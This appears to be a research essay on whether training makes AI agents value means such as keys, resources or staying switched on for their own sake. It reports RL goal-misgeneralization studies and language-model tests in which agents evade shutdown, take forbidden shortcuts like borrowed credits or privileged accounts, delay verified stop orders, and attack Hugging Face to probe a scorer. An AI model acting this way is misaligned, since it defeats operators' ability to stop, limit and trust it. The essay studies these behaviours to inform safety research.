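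An experimenter could adapt the test proposed for animals by having people earn and spend an unfamiliar kind of point 200 times. In one group the points would buy a single reward, and in the other they would buy any of ten. Half of each group would always earn points on the same screen with the same button, and the rest would get a new screen and a new task every time. The experimenter would then announce that the points no longer bought anything, check that everyone had understood, and allow some time to adjust. Finally, people could earn more points through the old button or by an unfamiliar route, giving up a little real money either way.

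| Explanation | Who should persist most | How they should persist |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | People who always used the same screen | With the old button |
| Value cached through many uses | People whose points bought ten rewards | By either route |
| Dilution and fusion, if they carry over to stored value | People whose points bought one reward | By either route |

If everyone stopped, as the pigeons soon did when their tokens could not be exchanged for anything, that would be evidence against terminalization, at least after this amount of practice. If people persisted only until the experimenter asked what the points were for, the result would resemble overearning.

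The design would also need a group that earned points for one reward and exchanged them only 20 times. With 200 exchanges and ten rewards, each reward gets only about 20 exchanges, so a weaker attachment in the ten-reward group could come from less practice with each reward instead of from dilution. The added group would help separate the two explanations. If the ten-reward group persisted more than this group, the extra uses would have strengthened the attachment, and if it persisted less, they would have weakened it.

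## Reinforcement-learning agents trained on many tasks

Researchers can choose every task that a simulated agent meets, whereas people come to an experiment with decades of practice in using money and points. This control lets researchers test whether training on many tasks gives an agent general-purpose behaviours, such as moving obstacles or gathering information, and whether the agent keeps using them where they don't help. Large projects have produced good evidence that agents develop these behaviours, but the evidence on whether they persist where they don't help is thinner and comes mostly from small agents in mazes.

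### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world with boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders score a point while all of them are out of sight and lose a point while a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite score. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, but they earn nothing for doing so.

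They learned to use the objects anyway. After roughly 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. About 75 million games later, the seekers had learned to get in by using ramps, and after another 10 million the hiders were taking the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. By 380 million games, the seekers could stand on a box and ride it to the shelter, so the hiders learned to lock all the boxes before they started building.

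The agents played only one game, but its layout and the numbers of players and objects varied. When Baker and colleagues reduced this variation, fewer strategies appeared. They also gave experienced agents new tasks that tested skills such as navigation and construction. On several of these, the agents learned faster or ended up doing better than agents without the experience, but the differences weren't drastic. Baker and colleagues think the skills were too entangled to adapt easily. The new tasks measured success, so they don't show whether an agent kept locking boxes for no reason.

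### XLand and its successor

The tasks in DeepMind's XLand are far more varied. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) built each task from a three-dimensional world, a goal for each player, and a choice of other players. Goals combine simple relations, for example "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or see an opponent". The agent receives a description of its own goal but doesn't observe its reward as it plays. During training, the system kept changing the tasks to suit the agent's progress, which worked better than drawing them evenly from all possible tasks.

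After playing 700,000 different games, the agent could earn some reward in every held-out test task that humans can solve. It also did well at versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag, which it had never played. On an unfamiliar task, it often experimented until it recognized that it had reached a rewarding state. It sought out other players to see what they were doing, and it tagged players who were holding an object relevant to its goal, which removed them from the world for three seconds. Stooke and colleagues describe these behaviours as generally applicable rather than the best possible for any particular task.

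The agent tagged players who held the object, whatever they intended to do with it. Tagging makes sense against a rival, but it is wasteful if the other player is about to put the object where the agent wants it. This looks like a useful behaviour persisting where it doesn't help. However, XLand players can't see one another's goals, so tagging every holder may be a reasonable policy for an agent that can't tell rivals from helpers.

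*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) tested a later agent, AdA, on 30 held-out, hand-designed tasks. AdA got several tries at each task, and its score improved with extra tries on more than 80% of the tasks. On most tasks it improved about as quickly as human players. Broad training may therefore have two opposing effects on persistence. It gives an agent more chances to store the value of a means that serves many goals, but it can also make the agent better at noticing when its usual approach isn't working.

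High scores on new tasks don't show what an agent has stored. An agent that looks behind a wall before fetching a sphere may be planning, following a habit or acting on a stored value for gaining information. All three produce the same score whenever looking helps, so a test to tell them apart has to include tasks where looking wastes time.

### Keys without chests

Langosco, Koch and colleagues created such a case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In goal misgeneralization, an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. One of their agents moves through mazes that contain keys and chests. It picks up any key it comes across and uses up one key to open each chest it reaches. It is rewarded for every chest it opens but not for keys.

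The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key could open a chest and collecting all the keys was always worthwhile. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. An agent that valued having keys would have no reason to do that, so this one seems to have stored a cruder attraction to the sight of a key. It can't have been following a memorized route, because the mazes were new.

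Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to seek keys partly because collecting keys succeeds more often than opening chests and was still correlated with reward in training. Another likely reason is that, like the agent for which computing time always helped, it never had to practise ignoring a means that was useless. Language-model agents may start with a similar attraction. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that goal-like objects with no function influenced one such agent, perhaps because it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

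The better-known result from Langosco and colleagues concerns CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. It had confused the coin with the end of the level, which always occurred together in training. The keys experiment is much closer to the caching argument because the agent does need keys to open chests, both in training and in the test. Its mistake is to keep collecting them after it has enough.

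The experiment still doesn't show terminalization. The agent gave up some reward for useless keys, but it never had a chance to learn that they were useless, because it wasn't learning during the test and its network kept no memory from one step to the next. Keys also had only one use, so the experiment can't show whether many uses would have strengthened the attraction.

### Adding cases where the means is useless

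Small changes to the training tasks can prevent many of these failures. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues got much better results when they placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. The correction may not require rewards, since *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to pursue the coin after further experience in the new levels without rewards.

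The best evidence on keys comes from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025). They rebuilt the task with two kinds of maze: ordinary ones with three keys and ten chests, and ones with surplus keys, which had ten keys and three chests. They varied the share $\alpha$ of training mazes with surplus keys from none to all. With standard training, agents kept collecting too many keys until $\alpha$ reached about 10%.

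The reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and an agent plays perfectly in ordinary mazes but scores 0 wherever there are surplus keys. Its average loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\times 0 + \alpha \times 1 = \alpha$$

If $\alpha$ is 1%, the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible average, and training that stops this close to the optimum may never correct the mistake. The actual loss is usually smaller, because an agent that collects too many keys still opens some chests. In this task a reward loses only 0.1% of its value for each step of delay, so a 20-step detour for a useless key reduces the next chest's value by about 2%. The loss is large only if the agent runs out of time.

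Compared with results from other tasks, the 10% threshold doesn't suggest that means are especially hard to unlearn. In one task, a mouse had learned to go to a corner where it usually found cheese, and standard training also needed about 10% of mazes to have the cheese elsewhere. In another, the mouse had learned to go to a dish that usually held the cheese, and 1% was enough.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried methods that choose mazes where the agent has high regret, which is the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. If an agent wastes time on surplus keys, its regret is high in mazes that contain them, so those mazes come up more often. Given the true best scores, the researchers' strongest method prevented this mistake even when only one maze in 100,000 originally had surplus keys. When the method had to estimate the best scores from the agent's past results, it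 did worse on the keys task than standard training. The agent had rarely done well in mazes with few chests, so its past results were a poor guide to the best possible score.

These results fit the formula for the amortization payoff, in which a stored value is worth less the more often it misleads. But the researchers varied only how often surplus keys appeared, not how many different things a key could do, so the results don't show whether generally useful means are harder to give up.

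### Looking for the stored value

Perhaps researchers could skip these behavioural tests and read the stored value directly. Many reinforcement-learning agents seem to make this easy because they have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state. The critic's estimate is a cached value in the sense used here, and it guides the actor's training.

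Langosco and colleagues examined the critic of their CoinRun agent, using 950 images from different stages of the game. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and did not differ discernibly between images with a coin and images without one. Both results matched the agent's behavior. The researchers then made the wall at the end of the level passable. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, where the coin had usually been in training, but the actor kept running right and went through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

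The critic had stored a value for reaching the wall, while the actor had learned something more like "go right". Someone who read only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour. Langosco and colleagues didn't examine the critic in the keys task, so we don't know whether it gave surplus keys a high value. Even if it did, an experimenter would still have to watch the agent to know how it behaved.

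Another approach is to infer values from many choices. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them again with a different object. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 possible pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Most choices were consistent with each agent having a single score for each object. Scores estimated from three quarters of the pairs predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

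Agents often kept values from the first stage after the second. For example, an agent that trained on blue diamonds and then on crosses of another colour still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. A simplified version treats all features as equally easy to learn. Training raises the goal's value to some target $V^{*}$, and the goal's two features share the increase equally:

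$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \frac{V^{*} - (w_{\text{colour}} + w_{\text{shape}})}{2}$$

Here $w_i$ is the value of either feature of the current goal. The table shows what happens if $V^{*}$ is 4 and all values start at zero.

| Training so far | Red | Diamond | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Then red cross | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Then red ring | 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

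After the first stage, redness already supplies half the value that the red cross needs, so the cross shape gains only 1, instead of the 2 it would have gained if the agent had trained on the red cross alone. With each further red goal, redness would account for more of the value and the new shape for less. If a means that serves many goals behaves like a shared feature, it should end up with a high stored value while the individual goals get little. Mill would have expected this, but the dilution effect suggests the opposite for people.

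This is a strong conclusion to draw from a simple model. Brown and Young trained their agents in at most two stages, so the last row is an extrapolation. Colours and shapes are also features of the goal, whereas a key is something the agent needs on the way to the goal. Real features differ in how easy they are to learn. Crosses strongly affected the agents' preferences, while black, the colour of the maze walls, had little effect. The researchers' full model allows for such differences, and it predicted the favoured object in about 88% of clear cases. A version that ignored the first stage was right in 77%, so the agents' histories mattered.

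Agents with more varied training also pursued a wider range of objects. Longer training could explain some of this, because every agent trained on more than two features went through two stages. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so they couldn't measure how much chance affected each result.

The persistence of old values is only weak evidence of terminalization, because the second stage of the analysis that showed it contained only the new goal. An agent that had learned to like blue diamonds never encountered a worthless one, so nothing corrected its preference. The value of diamonds stays at 2 in the table for the same reason. Brown and Young's equations for training with a useless object in the maze do lower that object's value. An untested old value is still a concern for anyone who plans to use the agent in new situations, but terminalization requires the value to persist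 even when the agent encounters the object and finds it worthless.

### The missing experiment

These studies come close to testing whether frequent and varied use makes a means harder to give up. An experimenter could do so by combining the keys task with XLand's variety. Suppose there are 20 kinds of task, and every agent plays a million episodes. Depending on the task, a key might open a chest, start a lift or switch on a light. The experimenter would train three groups of agents:

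| Group | Episodes in which keys help | Kinds of task in which keys help |
|---|---|---|
| Rare use | 50,000 | 1 |
| Frequent use in one task | 500,000 | 1 |
| Frequent use in ten tasks | 500,000 | 10 |

Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of frequency, and comparing the last two, which use keys equally often, would show the effect of having many uses. All the agents should also meet useless keys in the same number of episodes, say 100,000, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that episodes with useless keys make a large difference. Before going further, the experimenter should check that all the groups are equally good at getting keys when they need them. Otherwise, an agent might stop merely because it finds keys hard to reach.

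Then keys would stop working in every task, and picking one up would cost a small, fixed amount of reward. The agents would continue to learn. Let $k(t)$ be the share of available keys that an agent collects after $t$ further episodes, and $k_0(t)$ the share collected by a comparison agent that never found keys useful. The excess is

$$E(t) = k(t) - k_0(t)$$

and the experimenter would record how many episodes it takes to fall by half. If an agent starts by collecting 90% of the keys and the comparison agent stays at 10%, the excess has halved when the first agent collects 50%. A frozen copy of each agent, which can't learn any more, would show how strong the attraction was before any correction.

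To separate planning from stored values, the experimenter could give the agents written rules, much as XLand agents receive their goals. The rules would describe what keys can do in each training task, then specify in the test that keys do nothing. An agent that works out the value of a key afresh should stop collecting keys at once, while one that relies on a stored action or value may continue. The experimenter could then change how agents get keys, for instance by having them press a switch instead of walking over the key. A stored action would not work with the switch, but an agent with a stored value for keys should still try to learn how the switch works.

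Slow unlearning could instead be due to a loss of plasticity, in which a neural network becomes worse at learning anything new after long training. Brown and Young note that their own results are consistent with this. The one-task group would also have had less varied training overall, since a single task took up half its episodes. The experimenter should therefore teach every group something unrelated to keys, such as a new colour for exits, and compare how quickly each group learns it.

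If the ten-task group learned the new colour as fast as the one-task group but took much longer to give up keys, that would be good evidence that having many uses entrenches a means. If both groups gave up keys equally slowly and the rare-use group stopped sooner, frequency of use would be the better explanation. If the ten-task group gave up keys first and also learned the new colour faster, its varied training had probably made it more adaptable in general, as AdA's results suggest. If it was faster only with keys, the result would look more like dilution.

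## What tests and incidents show about language-model agents

Suppose a company asks a language-model agent, a program that lets a language model take actions such as running commands, to fix a spelling mistake on its website. The agent fixes the mistake and then requests access to the payroll system. It may have misread the job. Misreading becomes a poor explanation if the agent also reserves a week of computing time while summarising a report, asks to keep running after the user has said the work is finished, and each time says only that this might come in useful. It would then be behaving much like the agents that kept collecting keys when there were too few chests to open.

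### The marks of a stored value

An agent with a stored value for resources, access or continued operation should sometimes seek them even when they can't help with its task, while an agent that works out their usefulness each time should seek them only when the task calls for them.

| | Stored value | Fresh planning |
|---|---|---|
| When the means can't help | The agent still seeks it | The agent leaves it alone |
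| Reason given | None, or a very general one | A specific use in this task |
| Amount sought | Often more than the task needs | About what the task needs |
| Across unrelated tasks | A similar attraction in each | Depends on how useful the means is |

The first row matters most, because keeping a little spare computing power can be sensible until the agent knows it is useless.

Language models can also pick up such behaviour from human writing, which the maze agents did not learn from. People in that writing want money and fear death, so a model may argue for its own survival because characters in stories do. It could then show several of these marks even if staying switched on had never helped it in training.

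### Shortcuts that help and shortcuts that don't

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) came closest to testing the first row. They gave ten models seven office jobs in a simulated computer workspace. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking cloud credits from another team, using an account with more privileges, or disabling the controls that were about to shut down a machine.

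Each model did every job three times in each of eight versions, which makes 1,680 runs. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Four of the versions are especially relevant here:

| Version of the job | Shortcuts taken in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
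| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |

The agents had permission in both of the last two versions, so the difference probably comes from whether the shortcut was useful. Agents with a strong stored value for credits or access would have taken many of the useless shortcuts too. The test could have missed a weak stored value, since one case in 210 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.6%, even if we treat the runs as independent.

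Most of the agents' explanations are also consistent with planning. In an audit done largely by other language models, 83 of the 86 cases looked like real shortcuts towards the task. In 78 of these, the agent explained how the shortcut would help, and in 74 it had tried the official procedure first. In one run, the approved measures left a budget 500 credits short, and the model GLM-5.1 took exactly 500 credits from another team. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall instead of taking credits.

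### Resisting shutdown during a task

Continued operation is harder to test, because staying on is nearly always useful to an agent in the middle of a task. This problem affects the best-known shutdown tests, which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at the AI safety organization Palisade Research published in 2025.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a test in which thirteen models solved maths problems, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 evaded the shutdown and answered further questions in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's message also told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

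*The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that some models resisted shutdown up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction to allow it. Most models resisted more when this instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's messages.

Thorstad doesn't find the initial rates surprising, because the researchers had told the models to complete a task and given them no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) makes a similar argument and reports its own version of the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted shutdown immediately in only 7% of 1,000 episodes, although this strict measure counted even an attempt to save its work as a failure. When it was told in advance that it should comply, it did so in 84%. When DeepMind's researchers said clearly that shutdown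 took priority over the maths problems, it complied every time, even when they added that a newer model would replace it.

In another version, the shutdown instruction arrived only after the model had submitted its answers, so staying on could no longer help with the task. Gemini complied in all 1,000 episodes, and o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 of theirs. This is good evidence against a strong stored value for continued operation, but it can't rule out a mild preference that any clear instruction overrides. An experimenter could test for one by letting an agent that has finished its task choose whether to keep running, with a small penalty for doing so and no instruction either way.

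In the discussion that followed, one of the DeepMind researchers distinguished an agent that avoids shutdown to finish a particular job from one that has learned in training to preserve itself in general. He thought the first kind was enough to explain the results. A critic replied that the theory of instrumental convergence predicts this reasoning from a particular job, and that more capable agents will find reasons to avoid shutdown in more situations. Both points can be true. Planning alone may be enough to make an agent resist shutdown, but that resistance isn't evidence that the agent has stored a value for survival.

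Researchers on both sides have since agreed that much of the resistance came from something like a drive to complete tasks. Finishing is a better candidate for a stored value than survival, because training rewards finishing in almost every exercise. An agent that valued finishing might keep working even after learning that nobody wanted the result.

### Stopping when the work has lost its point

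A newer shutdown test, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), includes a case of this kind. It inserted stop requests into recordings of agents at work and asked seven models to continue from there. Two sets of recordings came from standard tests of programming and computer skills, and the third came from real developers' sessions. The models could check a digital signature to verify that a request came from a trusted operator. Across 63,000 trials, they failed to comply 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of the time in the three sets, respectively. The highest rate for any model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B in the second set.

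One of the six requests said that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the agent's changes. This request had the lowest rate of non-compliance in all three settings, with only 0.3% in the developers' sessions. The agents therefore seem to have stopped most readily when finishing the task no longer served a purpose, as we would expect if they were planning afresh. However, the requests also differed in wording, and when the researchers removed the signature check, a different request had the lowest rate.

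Doubt about who sent the request explains some of the resistance. Without the signature check, Qwen's rate in the second set rose to 47.5%, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23%. But if an agent obeys every stop message, anyone who can plant text in its files can stop it. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 planted messages, while Qwen stopped for none.

Some agents carried on even after verifying that a request to stop was genuine. In the developers' sessions, 60.8% of the refusals and delays came after a successful signature check. Kimi K3 verified one request but postponed stopping because it had not yet submitted a finished fix. Such a specific reason is consistent with planning, though the agent may give too much weight to finishing.

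### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents in these tests do short jobs under controlled conditions. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents went far beyond their assigned tasks during a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

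An unintended fault in the evaluation made many of the agents' tasks impossible. The agents had found a way to produce the expected answers but thought the scorer would reject any answer they had obtained improperly. Knowing how the scorer worked might therefore have helped them pass. They were seeking this information for a specific purpose, which looks more like reasoning than acting on a stored value for information.

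The agents also feared a check in the scorer that, as far as METR knows, OpenAI had not included. Much of their research was therefore unnecessary, but it doesn't show a stored value for information, because agents can plan such research from a false belief. To test for a stored value, an experimenter would have to tell the agents that nothing about the scorer could affect their results, then see whether they still gave something up to learn about it.

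During the incident, some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments that produced information for the group, which is harder to explain as each agent planning for its own score. But agents that believed the scorer was already going to disqualify them had little to lose, and may have seen helping the group as their best chance. The agents may also have learned to value cooperation in training. The evidence in METR's report isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

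If the agents had a stored value, it may have been for a passing score. They kept trying to get one on tasks they couldn't legitimately complete, and many recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. A passing score is also the one thing that every scored training exercise rewards. But wanting to pass the current test would explain the same behaviour.

### Turner's two predictions

Alexander Turner argued that training would reinforce power-seeking for its own sake, and predicted that agents would be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals. There is little evidence on this yet. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that researchers deliberately trained to treat their continued operation as worth preserving. In conversations based on 36 new scenarios, one version of this training produced especially strong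 self-preservation. Researchers can evidently instil such a value, but to test Turner's prediction they would have to put the same effort into instilling other goals and compare the results.

Agents also seem fairly easy to steer away from power. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated three jobs with the two Gemini models and blocked the official procedure. The agents took the forbidden shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in only 4 of 18 when given a general reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking policy.

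Turner's second prediction was that agents would seek power in unfamiliar situations, but not as part of a larger plan for power. The office jobs fit the claim about planning, since the researchers found no sign of coherent planning against the user's wishes. The July incident involved a great deal of planning, but the plan was to pass a test. The evidence is less clear on whether agents seek power in unfamiliar situations. Agents did sometimes take resources and disable controls, but mostly when this helped with the job, and outsiders don't know whether their training had included similar jobs.

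Tests and incidents so far give little support for Turner's account over ordinary planning. They don't refute it either, because in most tests the agent has a use for whatever it might take.

### Why transcripts can't settle the question

An agent's explanation may not reveal its motive. An agent attracted to computing time could easily produce a plausible use for it, much as a person who wants a new phone finds faults with the old one. In an experiment described in *Why did my model do that?*, the model Kimi K2 Thinking read a file containing a secret number. It called this legitimate 80% of the time when researchers asked in the same conversation, but never when they gave it the transcript and asked about the act in the third person.

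A missing justification doesn't show whether an agent acted on a stored value. In one of the three settings that Biyani and colleagues tested, 52.1% of non-compliant responses gave no justification. This would be expected if the agent was acting on a stored value, but also if it was just issuing its next command without comment. *Model Incrimination* argues more generally that a worrying action can have a harmless cause, such as confusion, so behaviour alone doesn't establish that a model is misaligned.

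Researchers can learn more by changing one fact and checking whether a model's decision changes. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model is consistent when it considers the same software upgrade twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. According to *Existential Indifference* (2026), the researchers infer a bias if the model invents switching costs in the first role and dismisses equal costs in the second. This comparison can reveal a preference that no single transcript would show, although the model might just be playing the part it was given.

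### Comparing a model with its earlier versions

Researchers can't tell where a model's preference for staying on came from just because the preference is consistent. To find out whether training stored it, they have to compare models with different training. In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues compared models trained by reinforcement learning with models trained on human preferences to see which were more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks about behaviour such as evading shutdown, self-copying and deception. However, finished models usually differ in many ways besides the type of training, so it is hard to attribute a difference in their behaviour to the type of training.

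*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the same benchmark to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. After the model had learned to imitate example answers, another language model judged that 25.0% of its responses showed instrumental behaviour. The rate rose to 38.2% after training on preferences between answers. During reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, for example on maths and coding problems, it reached 46.1% after 200 steps and fell to 11.8% by the end. The rate for a larger model from the same family also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%, but the researchers tested only that model's first and last versions.

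This counts against the simple idea that more reinforcement learning always produces more instrumental behaviour. It also fits the recurrence explanation, since a maths problem gives a model little reason to acquire resources or avoid shutdown, but recurrence doesn't explain why the rate fell so far below its starting point. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that this training narrowed the range of what the model tended to write.

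The rise during preference training may be more worrying. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a similar 2023 finding by Ethan Perez and colleagues that models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. But expressing a preference on a questionnaire doesn't show that a model would give something up to stay on.

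The OLMo results should be treated with caution, partly because two judges agreed on only 55% of responses at the peak. The researchers also capped response length, which could have cut the model off before it finished reasoning. If later versions reasoned for longer, the cap alone might have lowered their scores. Some prompts also suggest the behaviour they are meant to test for. In one, the model is told that climate sceptics might disrupt a conference, then asked whether it would consider subtle ways of managing them. A high score can therefore reflect a willingness to follow the prompt's suggestion.

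A better comparison would test successive versions of one model on the useful and useless shortcuts of *Instrumental Choices*. At each stage of training, researchers would record how often the agent takes a resource it can use ($u$) and how often it takes one it knows is useless ($w$). In *Instrumental Choices*, these rates were about 8.1% and 0.5%. If training only makes the agent better at planning, $u$ may rise while $w$ stays near zero. If training also stores a value for the resource, $w$ should rise too.

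To find the cause, researchers could train two copies of the same model. Extra computing time would help the first copy in every exercise, but in a tenth of the second copy's exercises it would be useless, and taking it would lower the score. Both copies would start with the same habits from human writing, so any later difference in $w$ would come from the training exercises or from chance, and repeating the experiment would show how much was due to chance. The testing would be cheap, since Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues put the cost of rerunning their whole benchmark at about $300, but a small open model might not be capable enough to do the jobs.

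For the most capable models, only the developers can easily make these comparisons. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular reinforcement-learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour. That would require the training records and earlier versions of the model, as well as the transcripts.

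## Why a stored value that rarely misleads can still be dangerous

Suppose a comparison of a model's successive versions showed that training had stored a value for extra computing time. A sceptic might not be worried, because under the break-even formula, storing a value is worthwhile only if it seldom leads to worse choices than planning would. The values an agent ends up with should therefore nearly always be right, and their errors should do little harm.

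The formula multiplies how often a stored value misleads by the average harm per error, so rare errors can still matter if they are severe. Training can provide plenty of evidence about ordinary uses but almost none about a rare use where an error does great harm.

### One error in 10,000

Suppose each use of a stored value saves 10 units of planning, and one use in 10,000 leads to a mistake as bad as 100,000 units of extra planning. The expected loss per use is 100,000/10,000 = 10 units, which cancels the saving. Once we count the effort of learning and checking the value, the agent would do better without it.

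If the agent uses the value 400 times in training, the chance that it never makes the mistake is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{400} \approx 0.96$$

So in about 96% of training runs, the value looks like a clear gain of 4,000 units. In the other 4%, a single mistake wipes out the savings from 10,000 uses, and the agent would presumably drop the value. The average over many runs is correct, but a developer usually releases a model from one of them. A million uses in deployment then lead to about 100 mistakes, which together lose about 10 million units.

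Even 400 uses without a mistake are weak evidence that a stored value is safe, because the error rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, which would mean an average loss of 750 per use. It would take about 30,000 uses without a mistake to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 10,000.

Training can also understate the size of a loss. If every exercise is worth between 0 and 1 point, an agent loses no more for deleting a customer's only backup than for failing to fix a typo. Running more exercises doesn't help, because both mistakes still get the same score.

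Computer programs can also have faults too rare for testing to catch. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI coding agents write 69 programs to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Of these, 48 passed all 200 screening tests, but they failed an average of 387 times each on a million further test cases. A program with that failure rate has about a 93% chance of passing 200 tests, so the screening was unlikely to catch it. These were programming mistakes rather than misleading stored values, but a stored value that rarely misleads can likewise pass testing and then fail in use.

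Developers can narrow the gap by measuring probabilities instead of waiting for failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce an unwanted behaviour, even if it hadn't done so yet. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. They found that for large $n$ it roughly follows

$$-\ln Q(n) = A\,n^{-k}$$

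where $A$ and $k$ are constants fitted to the ten riskiest test prompts. Suppose $Q$ is 0.1% at $n = 100$ and 1% at $n = 1{,}000$. Then $-\ln Q$ has fallen by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. If it falls by a third with each further factor of ten, $Q$ is about 4.6% at 10,000 prompts and 13% at 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasting method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with up to 90,000 prompts that gave it different jobs and personalities, followed by multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. In the cases that matter most, where no test prompt had yet made the bad answer more likely than the good one, they were off by 0.14. The researchers point out that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in practice. The method also assumes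 that prompts in deployment resemble those in the tests, so it can't forecast how a model will respond to a kind of stop order that the tests left out.

### Errors that fall on stop orders

If a stored value for staying operational is wrong once in 10,000 decisions, those errors are probably concentrated in particular situations. Suppose a system receives one stop order in every 10,000 decisions. The stored value could be wrong for every stop order and right for every other decision. The average error rate would be one in 10,000, but the error rate for stop orders would be 100%. A manager could watch the system do excellent work for a year without learning anything about what would happen when she tried to turn it off.

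The same could happen when someone asks for resources back. Having more servers helps with job after job, until another team needs them.

The damage on these occasions also tends to be large, because people use stop orders to limit the harm from other faults. Suppose a fault unrelated to any stored value does 5 units of damage a minute, and an operator notices after ten minutes. If the system stops at once, the total damage is 50 units. If the system keeps itself running for a day, the total is about 7,200. The damage from resisting therefore depends on what else has gone wrong, and nobody can determine it from the system's record on ordinary jobs.

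### Copies that fail together

Thousands of people may use copies of one model, and all the copies have the same stored values. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same model can fail at the same time on the same inputs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a fault in one widely used model can spread to every application that depends on it.

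Copies that share a model can all make an error in the same hour, although sharing doesn't change the expected number of errors. Suppose one copy that hoards a server during a shortage does 1 unit of harm, and the harm grows with the square of the number of copies hoarding at once. A hundred such errors then do 100 units of harm in total if they happen at separate times, and 10,000 if they happen together.

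Shared errors can also fall on the same person repeatedly. An applicant whom one employer mistakenly rejects can usually apply elsewhere, but *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains why this is poor protection when every employer relies on the same model.

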